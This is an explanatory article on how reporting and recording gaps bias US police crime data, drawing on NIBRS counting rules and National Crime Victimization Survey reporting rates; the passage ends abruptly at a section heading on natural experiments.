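# Under-reporting in police crime statistics: how reporting and recording gaps bias crime datasets

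## How a crime becomes an entry in a police database

Police crime statistics are counts of the offences that police have recorded. Politicians and newspapers use them to argue about whether crime is rising, researchers use them to study its causes, police use them to decide where to send patrols, and developers use them to train crime-prediction models. The counts are lower than the number of crimes committed because a crime enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and the police then record it as a crime. Criminologists call the crimes missing from police statistics the dark figure.

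Even with a large dark figure of unrecorded crime, police records would rank a city's districts correctly by burglary if every district lost the same share of its burglaries before they reached the database. Comparisons become unreliable when the share differs between places, groups, offences or years. Someone with only the records cannot then tell a district with little crime from one where little of the crime is recorded. The losses happen at particular steps, and one ordinary case passes through most of them.

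### One burglary, step by step

Suppose a woman in Washington, D.C. comes home to find her back door forced open and her laptop gone. She has to notice the loss and recognize it as a crime, which is easier with a broken door than if the thief had come in through an unlocked window. Then she has to decide whether to call the police.

When someone in Washington, D.C., calls 911, an operator at the city's Office of Unified Communications logs the call and gives it a provisional category. The operators have no training in the D.C. criminal code, and the Metropolitan Police Department expects its officers to disagree with some of these categories once they reach the scene. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General describes the next steps in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). An officer goes to the scene, makes a preliminary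 investigation and writes an incident report in the department's records system, with an offence and a narrative of the facts. A sergeant or lieutenant checks that the offence fits the narrative, then approves the report or sends it back. Approved reports feed the department's daily totals and Crime Cards, its public database of individual incidents. The inspectors found that users with editing rights could still change the offence on an approved report without a second approval and without notice to the officer who wrote it. The department began to restrict those rights in April 2026.

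The number of database entries for a set of events also depends on someone's judgement, which is often made early and in a hurry. In August 2025, a D.C. police supervisor thought three calls were about a single event and told a dispatcher to log them under one complaint number. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together, all of which the police then recorded. Staff told the inspectors that such mix-ups are uncommon.

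The department also sends the case to the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which collects police records from agencies across the United States. In most places, the files go through a state programme first. The FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025) tells agencies to classify an offence after the preliminary investigation and to report what the police know, whatever a prosecutor or jury later decides. Our burglary becomes offence code 220, with fields for the method of entry, the stolen property and the date. If the police later conclude that no crime took place, they mark the offence as unfounded.

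Translating local offenses into federal categories can change how a case is classified. For instance, some local laws treat theft from a car as burglary, but NIBRS counts it as larceny because nobody entered a building. NIBRS counts shoplifting as burglary, however, if the shop had previously banned the shoplifter, because the ban made the entry unlawful.

### Reporting and recording

The steps fall into two phases. Reporting runs from the crime to the moment the police learn of it, and recording runs from then until the entry is finished. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) make the same distinction in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction...*. They put the share of crime reports that come from victims or witnesses at about 80% and the share from officers on the scene at about 6%, with the rest coming from alarm systems, other officials and even offenders. The police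 handle recording, but reporting depends mostly on the public, who may keep quiet because the loss is small or because they think the police could do nothing.

Three rates describe the losses:

- The reporting rate, r, is the share of crimes that come to police attention because a victim, witness or other person tells them.
- The recording rate, q, is the share of crimes known to the police that they enter in their database as crimes.
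- The recorded share, p, is the share of all crimes that end up in the database.

For crimes that reach the police by report, the probability that a crime is recorded is p = r × q, where r is the probability that it is reported and q is the probability that a reported crime is recorded. If N crimes took place, the police receive reports of r × N and record R = p × N. The remaining (1 − p) × N unrecorded crimes are called the dark figure. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.8, for example, 100 burglaries produce 50 reports and 40 records, leaving 60 burglaries unrecorded.

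Officers lower q when they write no report, cancel the record of a crime that did happen (unfounding), or enter an offence in a less serious category than the facts support (downgrading). A burglary recorded as criminal trespass is included in a count of all offences but not in a count of burglaries. For a single offence, it is therefore safest to define q as the share of known cases that police enter under that offence.

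Criminology and computer science use some of the same terms with different meanings. Wu and Frias-Martinez use "reporting rate" for the ratio of crimes in the police database to crimes that occurred, which is p in the notation above. They merge reporting and recording because local police forces almost never supply the information needed to separate them, and they note that other researchers commonly do the same. This simplification is reasonable for a model trained only on the finished database.

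The product p = rq does not show whether crimes are lost at reporting or at recording. An area with r = 0.9 and q = 0.5 and an area with r = 0.5 and q = 0.9 both have p = 0.45, but police in the first area discard half of the reports they receive, while half of the victims in the second never call. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite an example from Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and the police tended to accept their complaints. The police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report. Both of these groups would be under-represented in the records, but a campaign to encourage calls might help the racially mixed communities and do very little for the white working-class residents.

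### Crimes the police find for themselves

Burglary victims have a reason to call the police, but drug possession usually has no victim to report it. *Are You a Journalist Writing About Crime Data?* (Castellano, 2026), a guide for reporters, distinguishes victim-reported crime, which someone reported to the police, from police-discovered crime, which officers uncovered on patrol or during investigations.

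For crimes that police discover themselves, the chance of discovery replaces the reporting rate r. It depends on how many officers work in an area, whom they stop and what they look for. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods carry illegal drugs in a given week. If officers search one carrier in 50 in the first neighbourhood and one in 200 in the second, and record every find, the database will show 20 offences in the first and 5 in the second. The same number of people carried drugs in both, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from how often officers searched them.

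The national data count some minor offences only when police make an arrest. NIBRS divides offences into Group A, for which agencies report every incident they know of, and Group B, for which they report only arrests. Group B includes disorderly conduct, trespass, loitering and vagrancy, and driving under the influence. If a town's police arrest nobody for vagrancy, the FBI's figures will include no vagrancy from that town, however common it is there.

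A rise in arrests may mean that more people broke the law or that the police enforced it more strictly, and arrest counts alone cannot show which. Diaz (2026), in *2025 policing trend*, reported an analysis by FWD.us, a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, which found that arrests for minor offences, including vagrancy, rose in the United States in 2025 while violent crime fell to historic lows. More people may have broken vagrancy laws that year, but the fall in violent crime would also have left officers more time to enforce them.

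The division between crimes reported by the public and crimes discovered by police does not follow offence types exactly. Neighbours phone about drug dealers, and a patrol officer may be the first to see a smashed shop window. But burglary records depend mainly on the public's willingness to call, while drug possession records depend mainly on police deployment, so a dataset that pools them combines two different processes.

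### Uniform and differential gaps

Comparing two places by their records means dividing one recorded count by the other. Since R = p × N in each place,

R_A / R_B = (N_A / N_B) × (p_A / p_B)

The first factor on the right is the ratio of true crimes, which is the comparison a reader wants. The second is the ratio of the recorded shares. If the two places have the same recorded share, however low, the second factor equals 1 and doesn't affect the comparison. With p = 0.4 everywhere, districts with 1,000 and 1,500 burglaries record 400 and 600. Both counts are 60% too low, but the ratio between them is correct. This is a uniform gap. When the recorded shares differ, the gap is differential, and the ratio of recorded counts is off by the second factor.

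Invented figures for two districts show how far that can go.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries that took place (N) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Reporting rate (r) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Burglaries the police hear of | 600 | 525 |
| Recording rate (q) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Burglaries in the database (R) | 540 | 420 |
| Recorded share (p) | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Dark figure | 460 | 1,080 |

District B has 50% more burglary than District A but looks safer in police records. A has 0.67 times as many burglaries as B, but the share that gets recorded is 1.93 times as high in A. Multiplying the two gives 1.29, so A appears to have 29% more burglary than B. A police chief who divided a burglary squad according to the records would send 56% of it to A, which has 40% of the burglaries.

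The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of A's recorded share to B's exceeds the ratio of B's true crime to A's, which is 1.5 here. Most of the distortion in the example comes from reporting, the first phase. If police in B recorded burglaries at the same rate as police in A (q = 0.90), B would still show only about 473 burglaries against A's 540 and would still rank below A. If residents of B reported as often as residents of A, with q left at 0.80, B would show 720 and the ranking would be correct. Other numbers would give other results, and an analyst who knows only p cannot run this check.

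The same arithmetic applies to one place in two different years. Suppose District A has 1,000 burglaries in both years and the reporting rate rises from 0.60 to 0.66, perhaps because the police have made it easier to report online. If the police record 90% of reported burglaries in both years, recorded burglaries rise 10%, from 540 to 594, although the actual number has not changed.

### Counting rules

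Two databases can also have different counts for the same events, even when every victim has called the police and every officer has done the job properly, because the databases use different rules on what to count.

One such rule concerns incidents with several offences. Until 2021 the FBI collected most of its figures through the Summary Reporting System, in which agencies counted only the most serious offence in an incident. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, gives the example of an incident involving a burglary and an aggravated assault, for which agencies would report only the assault. Its replacement, NIBRS, accepts up to ten offences per incident, so both would be counted. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP, 2021) advised its members on how to explain the switch because agencies feared that the public would mistake the new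 totals for a rise in crime.

Crime totals also depend on whether agencies count incidents or victims. NIBRS agencies count one offence per victim for crimes against persons, one per distinct operation for most property crimes, and one per vehicle for car theft. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives 580,454 burglary incidents in the NIBRS data for that year and 673,424 burglary victims, 16% more. For robbery, victims outnumber incidents by 28%.

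Police need rules for what counts as one incident. An archived FBI page, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, quotes the "Hotel Rule", under which an agency reports one burglary when a thief breaks into several units under a single manager and the manager is the person most likely to call the police. Ten burgled hotel rooms therefore make one entry, but the rule doesn't cover ten burgled flats whose tenants would each call the police themselves.

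A less obvious disagreement arises because datasets date crimes differently. Washington's Crime Cards uses the date an offence was reported. The FBI's NIBRS uses the date it occurred, or the start of the period in which it must have occurred, or the report date if neither is known. If a family leaves home on 28 December and returns on 4 January to find it burgled, Crime Cards counts the burglary in the new year, while NIBRS counts it in the previous one.

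The combined effect of these rules is visible even in Washington's homicide counts. For 2025 the city's own data had 126 homicides and NIBRS had 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers both counts correct by their own methods. It lists the differences in the rules without saying which of them produces the gap. Two of the differences would, by themselves, make the NIBRS figure higher. NIBRS counts victims while the city counts incidents, and NIBRS also includes cases from other agencies that work in the District, such as the transit police. The most-serious-offence rule should hardly matter, since few offences outrank homicide. That leaves the dates and the legal definitions. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that some victims died after an attack in an earlier year. If the police logged such a death as a homicide in 2025, it would count towards 2025 in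 the city's data but could fall outside that year in NIBRS. Few killings escape police notice, yet the two counts still differ by almost 9%.

Definitions also change over time. In 2013 the FBI adopted a broader definition of rape, dropping the word "forcible", and the national rate went from 26.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 36.5 in 2013. A model fitted to the series without adjusting for the new definition would show a 36% jump in sexual violence in one year.

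### What the national system covers

Agencies choose whether to take part in the FBI's programme, and some do not. For 2025, the FBI had data from 17,075 agencies, or 87.3% of those enrolled, covering 96.2% of the population. These figures include agencies that still send the old summary counts. NIBRS alone had data from 15,099 agencies, 498 more than a year earlier. They made up 77.2% of enrolled agencies and covered 89.5% of the population.

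The agencies that sent no data are mostly small. There are about 2,500 of them, serving about 12.9 million people in total, or roughly 5,200 each, compared with an average of about 19,000 for agencies that took part. Every city police department serving a million people or more supplied data for all twelve months. The missing agencies therefore have little effect on the national total, but they may leave large gaps in data on rural crime.

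Statisticians estimate the missing data. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NIBRS Codebook Supplementary Documentation* (2025) describes the two methods used in its joint programme with the FBI. Imputation replaces missing values with plausible ones, and weighting uses data from the agencies that reported to represent those that did not. The FBI's long-running national series combines old summary counts with NIBRS data converted back to the summary format, so a burglary that NIBRS recorded alongside an aggravated assault is again left out of the best-known annual figures. In 2021, when the FBI moved to NIBRS, so few agencies had made the change that the FBI says its estimates for that year are not nationally representative or comparable with other years.

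In *Are You Analyzing NIBRS Crime Data From the FBI?*, a guide for journalists and researchers, Castellano (2026) warns that the data contain errors and gaps and that their meaning shifts as the FBI rewrites its definitions. She also lists comparing crime rates across cities as a good use of NIBRS. That holds if a similar share of crimes is recorded in each city, which no one can establish from NIBRS itself.

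The 96.2% figure is the share of people who live where an agency takes part, not the share of crime that the system captures. Even an agency with perfect participation sends the FBI only its recorded crimes, R, and when an agency sends nothing, statisticians estimate its R. Estimating N, the total number of crimes, requires another source. For most offences against people and households, the obvious one is to ask the public directly what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police.

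## Victim surveys: who reports crime, who does not, and why

Many countries use victimisation surveys to ask a sample of the public whether they have been victims of crime. Examples include the Crime Survey for England and Wales and the US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which the Census Bureau carries out for the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS). NCVS interviewers also ask each victim whether the police found out, and the answers provide a direct estimate of the reporting rate, r. The answers don't measure the recording rate, q, because victims rarely know what the police later recorded.

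### How the survey works

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) describes the survey's method. Statisticians choose metropolitan areas and counties, then addresses within them. In a typical year the sample has about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. Anyone aged 12 or over at a chosen address is eligible. Interviews take place every six months for three and a half years, usually in person at first and later often by phone.

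At each surveyed address, one adult answers for the whole household about burglary, vehicle theft and other theft, and each member answers separately about violence and personal theft such as pickpocketing. The interviewer reads out short lists to jog people's memories. The list on violence includes weapons, thrown bottles, punches and threats, and ends with the request "Please mention it even if you are not certain it was a crime."

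A yes to a screening question leads to a longer form, the crime incident report, with questions about what the offender did, any injuries and what was taken. BJS classifies the incident from those details, whatever the victim calls it. A teenager who describes two boys taking his phone by force counts as a robbery victim even if he thinks of it as bullying. The form also includes a question about whether the police found out about the incident and a follow-up on the victim's reasons for reporting it or not.

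Respondents describe crimes from the six months before the month of their interview, so someone interviewed in January 2024 reported on July to December 2023. The 2024 survey covers crimes from 1 July 2023 to 30 November 2024. BJS counts them all under 2024, so survey and police figures for the same year cover different periods.

The survey's "reported to police" category is also slightly broader than the reporting rate r. It includes crimes reported by the victim, crimes reported by someone else, such as a neighbour or school official, and crimes where officers were already at the scene. Nobody had to report that last group, so the survey's percentages are slightly higher than r. Some respondents don't know whether anyone called the police. Of the 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people in the 2024 survey, 11.2 were known to police, 11.6 were not, and about 0.5 could not be classified.

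### What the survey misses

The survey excludes homicides because interviewers cannot talk to the victims. It covers crimes against people and households, so it also leaves out shoplifting, burglaries of shops and offices, and offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) lists the groups the survey leaves out: children under 12, people in prisons and nursing homes, people who are homeless, and tourists. Police records include crimes against all these groups.

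Many of the people the survey does try to reach do not respond. In 2024, 60% of eligible households took part, and 81% of eligible people in those households gave an interview, for an overall response rate of about 49%. Lohr, a statistician, notes that this was then the lowest rate in the survey's history, down from close to 90% in 1993. Men, Hispanic people and people aged 12 to 24 were less likely to respond. Only about 40% of people aged 18 to 24 responded, though this group suffers the most crime in a typical year. In 2025, the overall rate fell to about 41%, with response rates of 53% for households and 78% for people within them (Truman and Tapp 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). A lapse in federal funding also stopped all interviews in October and November of that year.

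BJS weights the answers to match known population totals, so if few young men respond, each one who does counts for more. Weighting works if the young men who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all victims respond, and 48% of them told the police. The other half avoid all officials, and only 36% of them told the police. The true reporting rate would be 42%, but the survey would show 48%. Nobody knows the real size or direction of this error.

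Victims also leave crimes out of the interview. Lohr gives the example of a woman who does not tell the interviewer about violence at home. Some people who hide a crime from an interviewer will also have hidden it from the police, so it is missing from both sources. This probably makes the survey's rate of reporting to the police too high for domestic violence. That rate was 64.5% in 2024, well above the rate for violence in general.

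### Reporting rates by offence

Tapp and Coen give the share of victimisations that the police heard about. The margins here are 95% confidence intervals worked out from their standard errors:

| Offence | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 44.7 ± 4.1 | 47.9 ± 5.3 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0 ± 16.0 | 23.6 ± 13.9 |
| Robbery | 42.4 ± 12.6 | 73.4 ± 10.4 |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1 ± 8.8 | 69.1 ± 10.8 |
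| Simple assault | 40.9 ± 5.1 | 40.4 ± 7.9 |
| All property crime | 29.9 ± 1.5 | 30.5 ± 2.2 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7 ± 5.0 | 40.7 ± 5.9 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4 ± 5.7 | 75.0 ± 7.3 |
| Other theft | 24.8 ± 1.6 | 25.4 ± 2.4 |

About half of violent crimes (about 3.3 million) and 70% of property crimes (about 8.9 million of 13.1 million) went unreported to the police. The property figure mostly reflects ordinary theft, which made up 10.6 million of the property crimes and 7.7 million of the unreported ones.

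These differences change the mix of crime that police see. For every 1,000 households, there were 79.3 ordinary thefts and 6.3 vehicle thefts, a ratio of almost 13 to 1. Police heard about 20.2 of the ordinary thefts and 4.7 of the vehicle thefts, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Even if officers recorded every report, police data would understate ordinary theft relative to vehicle theft by a factor of about three.

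### Why the robbery and rape figures jumped

Between 2023 and 2024, the reporting rate for robbery rose by 31 percentage points and the rate for rape or sexual assault fell by 22. Victims are unlikely to have changed their reporting habits so much in a year, and in opposite directions.

The jump is probably due to a smaller sample. In 2024 BJS tested a new questionnaire on half of the sample, so the old one, which produced these figures, reached only 109,341 people, down from 226,480 the year before. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Asher noted a similar jump for serious violence as a whole, from about half to over 60%, and thought the smaller sample was the most likely cause.

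The standard errors imply rough equivalent sample sizes. In a simple random sample of n crimes, the standard error of a share p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so n = p(1 − p)/SE². For robbery in 2024, n is 0.734 × 0.266 / 0.0529², or about 70, so the survey's figure is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 70 robberies. For rape or sexual assault, the equivalent sample is about 36 crimes.

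The same calculation for 2023 gives 59 robberies and 37 rapes or sexual assaults, although the sample was twice as large. Serious violence is so rare that even the full survey finds few cases, so estimates for individual offences are unreliable every year. Halving the sample made them less reliable, but it can't explain an odd result in 2023.

Sampling error could account for the fall in rape reporting. The change is about 2.1 times its standard error, which would happen by chance about once in 27 comparisons, and the BJS report makes dozens of comparisons. The robbery change is 3.7 times its standard error, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 comparisons. That standard error is suspect, though, because it implies that half the sample gave a more precise result than the full one. If the 2024 figure had half the precision of the 2023 one, the change would still be about three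 standard errors. Chance may explain most of the robbery change, but the published standard errors are not enough to tell.

American City & County's *Only Half Of All Violent Crimes Are Reported In 2000* reports that, on average from 1992 to 2000, police learned of 57% of robberies and 31% of rapes and sexual assaults. The combined rates for 2023 and 2024, weighted by the number of crimes, are 57% and 34%. Because these are almost the same as the earlier averages, it seems more likely that the 2023 and 2024 estimates erred in opposite directions than that victims changed how often they report.

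The swings can distort corrections to police data. A common correction divides the number of reports by the survey's reporting rate, so each reported robbery counts as 2.36 robberies with the 2023 rate and 1.36 with the 2024 rate. If the police received the same number of reports in both years, the corrected figures would show robbery falling by 42%. Using a reporting rate averaged over several years is safer.

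The reporting rate for violent crime as a whole is much steadier. The yearly figures in Tapp and Coen's appendix put it between 40% and 51% in every year since 1993, excluding 2006, which BJS considers not comparable. Still, *Criminal Victimization, 2021* (Thompson and Tapp, 2022) reported a rise from 40% in 2020 to 46% in 2021. If the amount of violence and police recording practices did not change, that rise would increase the police count by about 15%.

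### Why victims stay silent

The NCVS asks victims who did not go to the police for their reasons. The detailed breakdown by offence comes from a table of the 1990s, which the drug-policy group DrugSense keeps online. These are the main entries, as percentages of the reasons that victims gave:

| Reason for not reporting | Robbery | Assault | Burglary | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recovered, or offender unsuccessful | 17.0 | 20.3 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
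| Private or personal matter | 8.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Told another official instead | 3.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Not important enough | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Lack of proof | 7.4 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| Police would not want to be bothered | 10.7 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Police inefficient, ineffective or biased | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Fear of reprisal | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Victims give different reasons for not reporting assaults than for not reporting thefts. More than a fifth of the reasons given for not reporting an assault were that it was a private matter, which fits fights between relatives and acquaintances. Theft victims were more likely to say that the thief had failed or that they had got the object back. Burglary and theft victims also mentioned lack of proof much more often than assault victims did, probably because few of them saw the offender.

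The two complaints about the police together made up 19.5% of the reasons robbery victims gave for not reporting, compared with 15.1% for burglary, 10.7% for theft and 8.9% for assault. Fear of reprisal was also most common for robbery, but it made up only one in fifteen of the reasons given. *Fear of Reprisal and the Failure of Victims to Report a Personal Crime* (Singer, 1988) also found that most victims who did not report thought the offence too minor or thought that nothing could be done, and that few were afraid of the offender. Victims who are very afraid may not tell an interviewer either, so fear probably accounts for a larger share than surveys show.

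The table can't show how many victims distrust or fear the police. The category "inefficient, ineffective or biased" combines slow service with racial prejudice, and fear of the police has no category of its own. A victim who doesn't report a crime because he has an outstanding warrant, or because he thinks officers might hurt him, would have to choose "inefficient, ineffective or biased" or "other reasons".

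Victims' reasons for not reporting have shifted since then. BJS later studied unreported crime from 1994 to 2010, using broader categories and each victim's most important reason. According to Security Magazine's summary, the share of these victims who thought the crime not important enough fell from 21% in 1994 to 15% in 2010, while the share who believed that the police could not or would not help rose from 10% to 20%. The most common reason between 2006 and 2010 was that victims had dealt with the matter in another way.

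Victims' reasons for not reporting affect which crimes are missing from police data. If victims don't report mainly because the crime was minor, the records miss minor cases and keep the serious ones. If they don't report because they expect no help, the records miss serious cases too, and more of them where the police have a poor reputation. The share who expected no help doubled, which suggests that the second kind of loss had become more important by 2010.

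### What makes people call

More serious violent crimes are more likely to be reported. In 2024, victims or others reported to the police 70.1% of violent crimes with a weapon, 60.0% of those with an injury and 74.6% of those with a firearm, compared with 40.4% of simple assaults. The firearm rate was almost the same in 2023, at 74.5%, while the robbery rate changed much more. Even among crimes with both a weapon and an injury, 31% went unreported in 2006 to 2010, according to Security Magazine's summary.

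Vehicle theft has the highest reporting rate of any property crime. A car is valuable, the police have a fair chance of finding it by its number plate, and insurers generally want a police report before they pay. The survey cannot separate these motives. Insurance made up less than 2% of the reasons people gave for not reporting burglary and theft in the 1990s table, but only people who did not call the police are asked for their reasons, so the figure leaves out those who called to make a claim.

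Failed attempts also explain part of the reporting gap between vehicle theft and other crimes. Two thirds of the reasons owners gave for not reporting a vehicle theft concerned attempts in which the thief did not get the car, according to the tables in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization in the United States, 2008* (2011). Owners whose car is actually taken rarely fail to report it, so police data on vehicle theft are among the most complete for any offence, at least as far as reporting is concerned. Still, Asher noticed that the share reported had dropped by more than eight percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

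### Who reports

Reporting differs most clearly by age. In 2024, police heard about 21.9% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 and 57.6% of those against people aged 65 or over. The rates were similar in 2023, at 23.4% and 58.4%. Schools probably account for some of the gap, since in the 1990s table, 13% of the reasons for not reporting an assault were that the victim had told another official.

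Reporting rates differ enough by age to change which group appears most at risk. In 2024, teenagers suffered 29.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 and people aged 35 to 49 suffered 27.1, but only 6.4 per 1,000 teenagers and 15.6 per 1,000 of the older group were reported to the police. Police reports alone would make the older group's rate look more than twice that of teenagers, although the survey puts it slightly lower.

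Men and women reported at similar rates (49.7% and 46.0%). Reporting rates show no consistent pattern by income. Households with less than $25,000 a year had the highest rate in 2024, at 56.4%, but the second lowest in 2023, at 39.3%. Households with $200,000 or more had the lowest rate in 2023. Some of this variation is noise, but reporting did not rise steadily with income in either year.

In 2023 the police heard about 55.7% of violent crimes against Black victims and 41.9% of those against white victims. In 2024 the figures were 50.7% and 48.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Researchers often expect Black victims to report less, because many Black Americans have good reasons to distrust the police, but neither year's figures show this. The rate for Hispanic victims was 48% in both years. Asian and Pacific Islander victims had the lowest rates, 29.3% in 2023 and 40.1% in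 2024, but these are based on very few cases.

In 2023, the share of violent crimes reported to the police was 14 points higher for Black victims than for white victims, and differences in the seriousness of the crimes would account for less than one point of that gap. Rape, robbery and aggravated assault made up 46% of violent victimisations of Black people and 37% of those of white people. But the police heard about 50.6% of these serious crimes and 40.9% of simple assaults, so the difference in mix has little effect on the overall reporting rates. A finer measure of seriousness that included injuries and guns might explain more.

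The criminologists Min Xie and Janet Lauritsen compared reporting by the race of both victim and offender and found that it was highest for assaults in which both were Black. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that distrust keeps Black victims from calling the police. People can distrust the police and still call them in an emergency, particularly if they have nobody else to call. A high reporting rate also doesn't prove that the police then write a report.

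The survey is least informative about immigration status. Tapp and Coen give victimisation rates by citizenship, 13.4 violent victimisations per 1,000 non-citizens and 24.0 per 1,000 citizens, but no rates of reporting to the police. The lower figure for non-citizens could mean that they suffer less violence, or that some of them do not want to describe a crime to a federal interviewer and would avoid the police for the same reason. Researchers have learned more from how calls to the police change when immigration enforcement changes.

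### Cities, suburbs and the countryside

To compare places, BJS has to pool several years. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, did this for four, and found these percentages reported:

| Offence | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 38.4 | 42.5 | 51.0 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 13.5 | 29.1 | 52.4 |
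| Robbery | 63.0 | 49.0 | 72.8 |
| Aggravated assault | 49.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Simple assault | 32.3 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| All property crime | 25.1 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.7 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| Other theft | 20.4 | 27.9 | 31.4 |

City residents report a smaller share of crimes overall, so police data make cities look safer, relative to the countryside, than they are. In 2024 urban households suffered 181.6 property crimes per 1,000 and rural households 48.3, a ratio of 3.8. At the pooled reporting rates, police would hear of 45.6 and 17.4 per 1,000, a ratio of 2.6.

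The gap depends on the offence. For burglary, the urban, suburban and rural reporting rates are within two points of each other, and the differences are not statistically significant. For ordinary theft, the gap is 11 points. Burglary reports can therefore be used to compare a city with a rural county, although differences in police recording may still bias the recorded figures. Theft reports are not comparable in this way. Contrary to the general pattern, city residents report robbery more often than suburban residents do. A single correction factor for "urban under-reporting" would be about right for theft, unnecessary for burglary, and in the wrong direction for robbery when comparing cities with suburbs.

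Location in these figures means where the victim lives, while police databases record where the crime happened. If a man from the suburbs is robbed downtown, his case counts as suburban in the NCVS and urban in the police data.

"Urban" is also a broad category that includes both rich and poor districts, and police need figures for much smaller areas. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025), which searches two decades of Chicago incident reports for clusters of crime, cites a finding that 90.8% of US police departments have adopted hot spot policing, which directs officers to small areas with many recorded crimes. To know whether a hot spot has more crime or only residents who report more of it, a department would need the reporting rate for a few streets. A national survey of 240,000 people has perhaps a handful of respondents there, and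 in most years none of them will have been robbed.

The survey can rule out the assumption that poor or minority neighbourhoods always report less. Differences in reporting rates by race and income are small or change sign from year to year, and the highest rate that Xie and Lauritsen found was among Black victims of Black offenders. A developer who multiplied the counts in every Black or poor district by the same factor would add error wherever residents already call the police more often than elsewhere. Two poor districts in one city could still have very different reporting rates, which the national averages would not reveal.

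### The new questionnaire

Every reporting rate cited so far comes from a questionnaire that BJS last revised in 1992. According to Lohr, it still asked about thefts of car stereos, VCRs and compact discs. BJS spent several years developing a replacement that updates the screening questions, asks for more detail about each incident and where victims looked for help, and occasionally includes questions on police performance and community safety.

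In 2024 the Census Bureau split the sample at random within each area and gave half the old form and half the new one. The two halves lived through the same year in the same places, so any difference beyond chance comes from the questionnaires. These are the victimisations per 1,000 people, or per 1,000 households for property crime, from Tapp and Coen for the old form and Truman and Tapp for the new one:

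| Offence | Old form | New form | Change in estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 23.3 | 28.7 | +23% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | +62% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | −2% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | −3% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | +30% |
| Property crime without vandalism | 97.6 | 127.6 | +30% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 12.0 | 14.0 | +16% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | +42% |
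| Other theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | +31% |

Truman and Tapp's own total for property crime is 138.0, but it includes 10.4 for vandalism, which the old total left out.

The new form found 1.5 million more violent crimes and 3.9 million more property crimes. Asher's *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of* (2026) observed that the difference was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. Rape and simple assault fit this pattern well, as do robbery and aggravated assault, which victims mostly report and whose counts hardly changed. Vehicle theft does not fit, because the new form found 42% more of it even though it had the highest reporting rate in the 2024 survey.

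The extra crimes probably lower the reporting rate, by an amount that depends on how many of them victims reported to the police. For violence, the old form gives 11.2 reported victimisations per 1,000. If victims reported none of the extra crimes, the rate would be 11.2 out of the new form's 28.7, or 39%. If they reported them as often as the rest, it would stay at 48%. The same calculation gives 23 to 31% for property crime and about 15 to 24% for rape or sexual assault. Truman and Tapp publish no reporting rates from the new form, so these ranges are only calculated from the old form's rates.

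The higher count may be more accurate, because better prompts help people remember minor incidents. But prompts can also lead people to mention an incident from eight months ago as though it happened within the last six, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. The survey's previous redesign, in the early 1990s, also substantially increased the number of rapes and assaults that victims told interviewers about, according to the Office of Justice Programs. The measured dark figure therefore depends partly on how the questions are worded, and a later questionnaire may well enlarge it again.

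The change of form also makes comparisons between old-form and new-form rates misleading. Measured with the new form in both years, the violent crime rate fell from 28.7 per 1,000 in 2024 to 25.7 in 2025, though the fall was not statistically significant. Comparing the 2025 rate with the 23.3 that BJS published for 2024 would show a rise. Property crime fell by 19% on the new form, but comparing the 2025 rate of 111.2 with the old-form rate of 97.6 would show a rise of 14%. The 2025 estimates are preliminary, and BJS plans to publish the final ones in 2027.

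## Natural experiments: what changes people's willingness to call the police

The victim survey measures how often people call the police, but it is a poor guide to what would make them call more or less often. Asking people to predict their own behaviour doesn't help much. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) describes a survey by Bobo and Thompson in which 90% of white and 93% of Black respondents said they would report a burglary of their home, though only 35% of the Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, against 60% of the white ones. By contrast, burglary victims in the NCVS reported roughly four in ten burglaries to the police.

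Criminologists and economists look for natural experiments, events that occur on a known date, have causes unrelated to local crime, and change people's reasons for calling the police. The best-studied are changes in immigration enforcement and news stories about police violence.

### Less crime or less reporting

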